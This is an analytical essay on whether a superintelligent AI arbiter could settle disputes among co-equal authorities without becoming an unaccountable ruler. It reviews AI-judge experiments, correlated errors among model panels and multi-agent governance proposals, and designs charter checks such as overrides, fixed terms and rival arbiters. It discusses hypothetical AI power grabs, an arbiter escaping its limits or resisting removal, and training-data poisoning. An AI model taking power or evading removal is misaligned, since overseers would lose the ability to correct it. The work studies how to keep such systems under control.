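The second reply is better, though it makes the finding conditional: if people can't understand an authority's decisions, they can't hold it to account in the ways they now do. That is plausible and useful, but it leaves open whether a superintelligent arbiter's decisions would have to be incomprehensible. Rost thinks they would, arguing that a system limited to reasoning humans can follow would lose its advantage.

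But finding an answer can be much harder than checking one. The arbiter might search a million pumping schedules for one that gives the clinic its full supply and reduces no farmer's crop by more than a tenth. An engineer can then check the totals in an afternoon. People can benefit from the arbiter's speed, patience and knowledge of every well in the basin without following each step. Rost concedes that legitimacy would become a technical problem if the reasoning turned out to be opaque and nothing worse.

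Disputes over meta-rules are harder to check. No calculation shows whether "basin safety" includes dirty water. But such a decision may also need less superhuman reasoning, because it rests on reasons people have always argued about, such as what the drafters intended and what would be fair to farmers.

### The case for trusting it

A superintelligence might be more predictable than a court, which would help keep it from becoming a ruler. If the river authority knows how the arbiter would rule on a crop ban, it can plan around the charter instead of hoping for a favour. Few human judges could tell people whether an act is legal before they do it and then be bound by the answer, but *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It* (Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren, 2025) describes a hypothetical legal system in which people can get such an answer by querying a statute.

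A superintelligent arbiter could also explain its rulings at greater length than a court, which writes one opinion, mostly for lawyers. It could spend an evening with each farmer in the basin and answer every question in terms the farmer knows.

A computer program may also be able to bind itself, which Hobbes thought no ruler could do. The four authorities could each keep a copy of the exact version they agreed on, run any case through it, and compare the result with the official ruling. This would reveal tampering if the program always gives the same answer to the same case and the authorities have the computing power to run it. They still couldn't foresee how it would decide a case nobody had thought to try, and a program that can't be changed would keep its faults.

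An arbiter with no interest in its own importance could decline cases and let the towns settle their own quarrels, which would be valuable because it would keep them in practice. But declining to rule can also favor one side. For example, Congress gained power when the Supreme Court stepped back in Garcia, and the crop ban stays in place if the arbiter refuses to hear the farmers' complaint.

Perhaps the strongest point in favour of a superintelligent arbiter is that it might not want power. Brutus expected judges to enlarge their own authority, and a system without vanity or a career would lack that motive. Rost considers several reasons why a superintelligence might accept correction. Its makers might have given it that value, or built it so that it couldn't escape its limits, which nobody knows how to do at that level of capability. It might also conclude that it governs better when people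 trust it and can overrule it. Any of these would make a power grab less likely, but none would close the three routes, because in those the towns hand over the power or are grateful afterwards that the arbiter took it.

### How AI has done as a judge

The evidence so far supports the claim about predictability. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 American federal judges. Some versions made the defendant more sympathetic, and some made the lower court's decision fit precedent better. Sympathy swayed the judges, while GPT-4o followed precedent regardless of sympathy, as law students had done. Attempts to prompt it to behave more like a judge mostly failed.

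A second experiment, on which jurisdiction's law should apply to a case, is closer to the arbiter's first job. Human judges gave inconsistent answers and made some errors of fact and law. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, from the University of Chicago Law School, describes an April 2026 lecture in which Eric Posner said the models made no such errors. Posner wasn't sure this was praise and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?"

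*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared three models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in about 50,000 decisions. The models' decisions varied far less than the people's. But the people balanced the legal rule against what seemed fair in the case, while the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to do justice.

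*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) reports that every model's criminal sentences were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were, and interprets this as a sign of greater accuracy. The result is better evidence of consistency, because a machine that always gave the average sentence would score best on this measure even if judges as a group were far too harsh.

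All of these experiments tested language models on short written cases, and some of the models are now two generations old. Later systems may balance law and fairness much better. The experiments also couldn't show how a model behaves when its own authority is in question, because none of the cases involved that.

Existing services don't test it either. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* explains that a human arbitrator reviews the AI's work and issues every award. The parties can correct the AI's summaries of their own arguments, but they never see its analysis of the main issues or its draft of the award. If the human arbitrator changed only one draft in fifty, the AI would in practice decide most cases, and the losing side would have no way of knowing.

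Courts are an uneven safeguard. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) describes how a Québec judge annulled an award in April 2026 in which an AI tool had invented every legal citation. American courts generally can't examine an arbitrator's reasoning, and the law professor David Horton told Bloomberg Government that an invented citation might not be enough to overturn an award there. Still, the people overseeing each of these AI systems can correct it or switch it off.

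### Where the discretion goes

A perfectly consistent arbiter would never favour the clinic in one dispute and the farmers in another when the relevant facts were the same. Removing that discretion is valuable, because people usually fear uneven treatment from a judge. But somebody still had to decide how the arbiter interprets unclear rules, and that choice now governs every case involving such rules.

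*The AI's Philosophy of Contract* shows how much advice can depend on which AI model gives it. Rizner, who works for a legal software company, and Matthew Krzus asked five models whether to break a contract when a better offer comes along and the other side would be fully compensated. They collected 158,388 answers. On the same facts, GPT-5 advised breaking the contract every time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. All five models correctly worked out the price at which breaking the contract would be profitable, but they differed on whether a promise is a moral commitment or an option to perform or pay.

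Suppose the upstream town has promised to release water in August, and a bottling company offers twice as much for it. Whether the town may sell the water and compensate its neighbour could depend on which model the four authorities chose years earlier, probably without checking how it treats promises. Small changes in the instructions also mattered in Rizner's study, so a single sentence in the arbiter's instructions could matter more than most clauses of the charter. Telling the model to act as the client's attorney made Claude Opus 4.1 recommend breaking the contract 24.4 percentage points more often, and made Gemini 2.5 Pro do so 21 points less often.

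In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen dispute the related claim that judges make fewer subjective choices when they consult language models about the meaning of legal texts. Outsiders may also influence the models. A speaker at a Harvard Law School panel described research by Google scientists in which as little as $60 spent on expired web domains was enough to plant a false fact in a model's training data.

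Gandall and Kieffaber welcome the shift from judge to designer. Their company sells Arbitrus, an AI system, as a complete replacement for a human arbitrator. Gandall and colleagues write that the remedy for a bad ruling is "an amendment to the machine" instead of an appeal. They expect the winner of an unclear case to help fix the rule, because the machine's choice was close to a coin toss and the winner could lose the next such case.

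This reasoning depends on the machine being erratic, but its makers sell it as predictable. A consistent arbiter would read "basin safety" in the river authority's favour every time, so the river authority would have no reason to amend anything. The reasoning also depends on the parties being similarly strong. Gandall and colleagues admit that large companies won't rewrite their contracts just because customers are angry about losing, and they say there isn't really an answer to this. They predict an "Arbitration State" in which private systems gradually displace public courts and companies decide what the law is on their own platforms.

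So consistency moves discretion from individual cases to the design of the system. This can be an improvement, because a design is easier to test in advance than a judge's mood, and the four authorities can argue about it openly before they know who will benefit. It is a loss if they have no part in the design or can't change it afterwards.

### A kind apex

The heads of the leading AI companies argued publicly about a version of this problem in November 2026. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic staff thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI had both spoken against such a handover. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic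 CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reported that he wrote that society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he also accused rivals of using slogans about human control while building much the same products, and that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed.

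None of these executives publicly defended rule by AI. Amodei distinguished between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task, such as driving a car, but an arbiter does some of both. The same system could decide who gets water from one tap during one drought, which looks like a task, and what "basin safety" will mean from now on, which is government.

A defender of the benevolent arbiter could accept that it would be an apex and see no harm in that. If it is kind and nearly always right, the clinic gets its water, the flood wall gets built, and the towns avoid a stalemate like the one that left Poland with two camps fighting over a courthouse. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. The arbiter might easily meet that standard. Rost thinks this is the most promising defence, but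 it works only if people can still judge the arbiter's record for themselves.

The philosopher David Estlund argues that knowing best doesn't give anyone the right to rule. A doctor may know exactly what a patient should eat and still have no right to make the patient eat it. Many people in the basin might gladly give up some self-government for a river that never fails them, and it would be arrogant to call them irrational, but they would still have less self-government. Even if the arbiter is benevolent, the towns are co-equal only if they could do something about a change in how it treats them.

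A benevolent arbiter could also help by noticing that the towns had come to depend on it and working to end that dependence. James Madison warned in *The Federalist* against relying on "parchment barriers" to restrain ambitious officials, few of whom would do this. Promising never to misuse the valves would not be enough, because the towns would still depend on that promise. The arbiter would have to hand the valves back and teach the towns' engineers to run them, while the towns still had engineers to teach. The towns would then no longer depend on its promise, even if its intentions later changed.

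## Ways to divide or limit the arbiter's work

The four authorities can't rely on the arbiter to give back control of the valves, so they would have to write limits on it into their charter. They could split its work, use rival arbiters, require people to carry out its rulings, or make it easier to overrule or leave.

The four tests are whether the arbiter judges its own jurisdiction, whether the units can refuse or reverse its rulings, whether they can replace it without its consent, and whether it needs their help to enforce its rulings. One workable check is enough to keep an arbiter from being a hidden apex. But any check can fail, so the drafters would want more than one, and most of the available checks bring back a problem the arbiter was meant to solve.

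### A separate system for each job

The authorities could give each of the three jobs to a different system. One would decide who controls the clinic's water in a drought, a second would collect the upstream town's half of the flood wall, and a third would interpret the charter. This helps with the first test, because the interpreter would no longer decide which cases it may hear. It helps with enforcement only if the system that collects the money answers to the authorities.

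Interpreting often involves ruling. If the interpreter's reading binds the other two systems, the interpreter does most of the ruling. Otherwise, each of the three systems uses its own reading of "basin safety".

The systems may also depend on the same facts. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) describes a design in which AI agents propose actions and separate components authorize them, so that no component can act on its own mistake. This works only if the components can't combine their powers. Even a checker that works perfectly will reach a false verdict if an agent gives it false information, so other components have to confirm the decisive facts. If the basin's three systems all used one model of the river, whichever system ran that model could settle nearly every water case. The authorities would need their own river gauges and staff to read them.

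### Rival arbiters

Hiring several arbiters helps with the third test, because the replacements are already at work. If both sides must agree on which arbiter hears a case, the upstream town can avoid paying for the flood wall by rejecting every name. If the complainant picks, companies have a reason to sell arbiters that favour complainants. Drawing lots to assign the arbiter avoids both problems.

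Two arbiters will eventually disagree. Suppose one rules in April that "basin safety" covers fertilizer, and another rules in June that it doesn't. The river authority then has contradictory rulings on whether it may ban the crop. A higher arbiter could settle the matter, but the concerns about a single arbiter would then apply to it.

The rule for such conflicts should therefore take as little judgment as possible to apply. For example, a reading of the charter in one case could bind only the parties to that case unless three of the four authorities vote to adopt it for everyone. The authorities would then keep control over what the charter means, but farmers would face contradictory rulings until the authorities voted.

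### Nine judges and two votes

Rival arbiters are less useful if they all make similar decisions. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues distinguish structural polycentricity, where several centres hold authority, from behavioural diversity, where those centres decide differently in similar situations. A system can have the first without the second. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, registered over a million agents within days, but elsiejang1 writes in *Moltbook and the pluralist turn in AGI governance* that they were overwhelmingly copies of the same Claude model.

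Using different models helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and an answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority's. If the average correlation between two judges' errors is *φ*, then *k* judges are worth

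k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

independent votes. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes. By the same formula, three judges would be worth 1.7 and a hundred would be worth 2.5.

The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member alone was right 71.8% of the time. Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong in about one case in eleven. More sophisticated ways of counting the votes barely helped. By the same measure, human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes across three sets of questions, so adding people to a panel might make it more independent, even if they know less about the subject.

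Retraining the same model doesn't help much either. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training. Their errors were more alike than those of different models on average, and the second judge added only 0.11 of a vote. On another set of questions, dropping one group of similar judges would have corrected 150 of the panel's 319 wrong verdicts, but this would have required knowing which group to drop.

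The problem may grow as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors, even when different companies built them on different architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend, and warned that people will rely more on AI oversight just as the models' mistakes become more similar and harder to spot. Comparing the models' answers may not reveal a shared mistake, because an error that is shared and internally consistent produces no contradiction, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out.

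Results from sentence puzzles may not carry over to a superintelligence. If future arbiters are nearly always right about how much water is in the river, their shared mistakes will hardly matter. But there may be no right answer about what "basin safety" means, and the arbiters could share a tendency to interpret it the same way. On the sentence pairs that all nine of Kohli's judges got wrong, about half of the wrong answers reported a contradiction where most people saw none. A shared tendency of that kind could give the river authority the same broad powers whichever arbiter was chosen by lot.

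Models can still differ. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues compared two OpenAI models, which disagreed about whether to exploit members in roughly a third of identical situations. *Positive Alignment* (2026) proposes letting many communities and institutions shape the underlying models from the start, which seems more promising than adding judges afterwards. The authorities could also test candidate models on old disputes and choose ones that disagree, though they would have to accept a slightly worse arbiter to get a different one.

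### Rulings that wait for people

If a ruling takes effect only when the towns' engineers carry it out, the arbiter passes the fourth test, and the engineers can refuse an outrageous order. But the downstream town owns the pipes, so it could also block the clinic's water, which would bring back the deadlock the arbiter was hired to end.

Writers on polycentric order disagree about vetoes. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) recommends spreading veto points around because they make a system harder to manipulate from the centre. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) lists veto points among the drawbacks of polycentric systems, along with duplication, inconsistent standards and delay. Both are right, because a veto can block good rulings as easily as bad ones.

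A compromise is to give two crews from different authorities access to each valve and let either carry out a ruling. A ruling is then blocked only if both crews refuse, and the arbiter still can't act alone. The crews might fight over the valve, but at least everyone would see it.

### Limits that a resident can check

The charter could bar the arbiter from judging its own jurisdiction and give that job to a small panel. This addresses the first test directly, but the panel will be weak if it has to ask the arbiter whether a case really concerns the river.

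Precise wording can make a limit easier to apply. It takes an expert to apply "matters affecting the river", but five residents drawn by lot could apply "how much water passes through these twelve valves during a declared drought" in an afternoon. But a short list leaves things out. This one wouldn't have let the arbiter shut the intakes after the solvent spill unless somebody had thought of spills beforehand.

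### Overrides that people can use

A joint right to suspend or override rulings helps with the second test. Rost adds that using an override must not require abilities its users lack. Suppose the towns suspect that a water ruling is wrong and ask the arbiter what would happen if they suspended it. It answers honestly that the reservoir would be empty in nineteen days. Nobody else can model the reservoir, so they leave the ruling alone. They would do the same if the arbiter were mistaken, and after a few such episodes the override is only a formality.

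The authorities should therefore be able to suspend a ruling for a short fixed period without giving reasons, and the charter should specify what happens to the water in the meantime. They also need practice running the river without the arbiter, and could do this for one week every spring, when mistakes do little harm.

An override can also hurt a weaker authority. If three of the four authorities can cancel any ruling, they can cancel the ones that protect the fourth. Requiring all four votes to cancel a ruling would again give the winner of each case a veto.

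### Terms that end by themselves

Fixed terms help with the third test, because the authorities don't have to prove anything against the arbiter to remove it. Rost's example is Cincinnatus, whom the Romans made dictator during a military crisis in 458 BC. Dictators could serve for at most six months and had to preserve the constitution. Cincinnatus dealt with the crisis in sixteen days and resigned.

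Fixed terms worked in Rome partly because a dictator who stayed on could expect trouble from people he knew. An arbiter faces no such pressure, and renewing its term would soon become a formality if the authorities had no alternative. Requiring three of the four authorities to approve renewal is safer than requiring all four, which would let any one of them shut the arbiter down, as the United States did with the WTO's Appellate Body. The term should also end in a wet month, with a simple rule for sharing water until a successor takes over.

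### Leaving for another arbiter

Exit lets a unit that distrusts the arbiter take its future disputes elsewhere without persuading anyone else. It disciplines the arbiter only if those who leave are hard to replace and can leave without a long wait. The units also need to own their records, since a new arbiter without, for example, thirty years of water data would be a poor substitute.

Exit works much better for debts than for water, because the clinic still depends on the same river after it changes its arbiter. If its new arbiter awards it the full supply and the river authority's arbiter orders a cut, somebody has to choose between the two rulings. A real right of exit therefore needs the same kind of conflict rule as a list of rival arbiters, and the departing unit must accept that rule before it leaves.

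### Proposals for many AIs

Several recent proposals predict or recommend that advanced AI consist of many interacting systems. Most of these proposals still include a common arbiter or rely on one that existing governments provide.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that general intelligence may first appear as a patchwork of specialized agents that trade with each other. They think such a market could be easier to govern than a single mind because people can watch its transactions. The market would have a central register of identities, automatic halts when activity looks dangerous, and AI judges from independent bodies to decide whether an agent has fulfilled a contract. They admit that this requires "some degree of centralised enforcement infrastructure", and that anyone who captured it could disable the safeguards or use them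 as weapons. The patchwork of agents might itself capture that infrastructure.

*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) took up this agenda and made the common arbiter explicit. A single Governance Engine stands over all the agents. Its Oracle looks for breaches of published rules, and its Controller punishes them. In one version, offenders go from a warning to a fine to suspension. If the penalty exceeds whatever an agent could gain by cheating, the agent does better by obeying, whatever its private goals. Because the rules are public and precise, the engine has less discretion than the basin's arbiter would. But it still watches all the agents and punishes any that break the rules, and the paper closes by describing its aim in Hobbes's terms.

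*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) divides power more thoroughly. AI agents with different owners write the working rules, ordinary software carries them out, and humans judge. The agents can't alter the foundational rules, but a human Override Panel can freeze operations, punish an agent's owner and amend the constitution. The panel's safeguards include a quorum of at least five, rotation, and a bar on members with a stake in the case. Even so, the panel has final authority, and penalizing a member takes a two-thirds majority of adjudicators.

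*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) comes closest to proposing a system with no common arbiter. It suggests that governments run AI systems with different values, such as equity or due process, to check companies' systems and each other. A labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm, while a court's AI might test whether an agency's risk assessments are constitutional. The paper doesn't say which system prevails when two disagree. Presumably the human branches of government would decide, which in the United States would usually mean the Supreme Court.

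In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing ... quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject the idea that reasonable people would eventually agree on one ethics, and they make polycentric governance one of their four design principles. They argue that diverse societies hold together through courts, legislatures, negotiation and habits of compromise, so their approach also relies on human institutions to settle conflicts.

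These proposals spread intelligence and values across many systems, but none explains how to do without a common judge. Most were written to prevent dangerous AI or moral uniformity, so the omission isn't really a fault. Still, having many AIs wouldn't by itself solve the basin's problem.

### The clinic's water under a new charter

Suppose the authorities start with the safer version of their charter, in which three of them can overturn a ruling or replace the arbiter and the towns' staff work the valves. They add three measures:

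- The panel that checks whether such votes are valid, now five residents drawn by lot for each case, also decides whether the charter lets an arbiter hear a dispute.
- A second system from a different developer hears one dispute in five, chosen by lot, so that the authorities always have a replacement that knows the work.
- Any two authorities can suspend a ruling once, for two weeks, without giving reasons. But no order, ruling or vote may leave the clinic with less than 24 cubic metres of water a day.

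The drought arrives, and the dispute over the clinic's water goes like this:

1. On Monday the river authority orders every user to cut back by a third. The clinic normally uses 30 cubic metres a day, so the order would leave it with 20. The charter's minimum applies automatically, and it gets 24. The downstream town wants to close the swimming pool and give the clinic its full supply. The cooperative insists that it alone decides what its patients need.
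2. On Tuesday the panel rules that an arbiter may divide water during a drought but may not decide which treatments the clinic offers.
3. The lot gives the case to the second system. That evening it awards the clinic 28 cubic metres, closes the pool, and takes two nights' irrigation from a farmer upstream.
4. On Wednesday the downstream town's engineers check the totals against their own gauge and open the clinic's valve.
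5. On Thursday the river authority and the upstream town suspend the ruling. They don't have to show that the arbiter misjudged the river. The panel confirms that two authorities voted, and the clinic goes back to 24.
6. The two authorities spend the next fortnight looking for a third vote to overturn the ruling for good. The downstream town is tempted, because it is hot and people miss the pool, but it refuses. The suspension ends and the clinic gets 28 again.

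Neither system judged its own jurisdiction, and neither could have enforced its ruling alone. Two authorities could pause the ruling, three could have reversed it, and the authorities had another arbiter ready. This arrangement passes all four tests.

The new charter was also much worse at getting water to the clinic. A single arbiter that worked the valves could have delivered the 28 cubic metres within a minute on Monday. Instead, the clinic waited two days and then went short by 56 cubic metres over the fortnight, perhaps enough to postpone some operations. The farmer has lost certainty, because nobody can know in spring which system will divide the water in August, and the system not chosen might have spared the irrigation.

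The new charter makes everyone less dependent on the arbiter's kindness, but the weak lose the most because they were the most likely to benefit from it. The clinic kept its extra water only because the downstream town chose to go without a pool. The minimum protects the clinic from the worst shortages, but it will be too low if the clinic doubles in size. A family whose well runs dry has no minimum because the drafters didn't think of them. A kind and competent arbiter with full control would probably have looked after both the clinic and the family.

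### The case for an open apex

Some people would find this trade absurd. They would argue that a river can only be divided one way at a time, so somebody has to decide in a drought, and the authorities should openly put one arbiter in charge. They would accept a single top authority if its power were narrow, visible and removable. Party bosses in American cities did harm partly because their power wasn't set out in any constitution, so reformers kept replacing mayors who weren't in charge. If the charter stated that the arbiter rules the river during a declared drought, residents would know whom to blame.

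Central banks are a respectable precedent. Their decisions affect everybody, and Rost cites the view that this is legitimate when they have clear, limited mandates and work in the open. Rost doesn't endorse putting a superintelligence in such a role, but suggests that any workable version would have to stick to fields where people can judge the results. Water supply is a good candidate, since anyone can tell when it fails.

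The Roman dictatorship shows that limits on an office can hold for a long time and then fail. For about three centuries the dictator's role was narrow and visible, he could be removed, and dictators generally gave up their power. Then Sulla revived the office in 82 BC without a time limit, and Julius Caesar later held it for life. Everyone in Rome could see this happening, but that was not enough once the dictator had an army and nobody could remove him.

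Removability therefore matters most. Narrowness will be the first condition to weaken if the arbiter succeeds, because the towns will gratefully give it more work. An arbiter that the authorities can actually remove isn't a hidden apex by the four tests, so defenders of an open apex and defenders of co-equal authorities may disagree less than they seem to. Both could accept one arbiter dividing the water for a season, with a fixed end date and a trained replacement.

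They would find it harder to agree about the charter. A ruling on "basin safety" affects farming, roads and whatever else people later connect with the river, and its effects outlast the drought. The power to make such rulings can be visible and perhaps removable, but it is hard to see how it could be narrow. An open apex is reasonable for running the valves in a dry summer, but much riskier for interpreting the charter.
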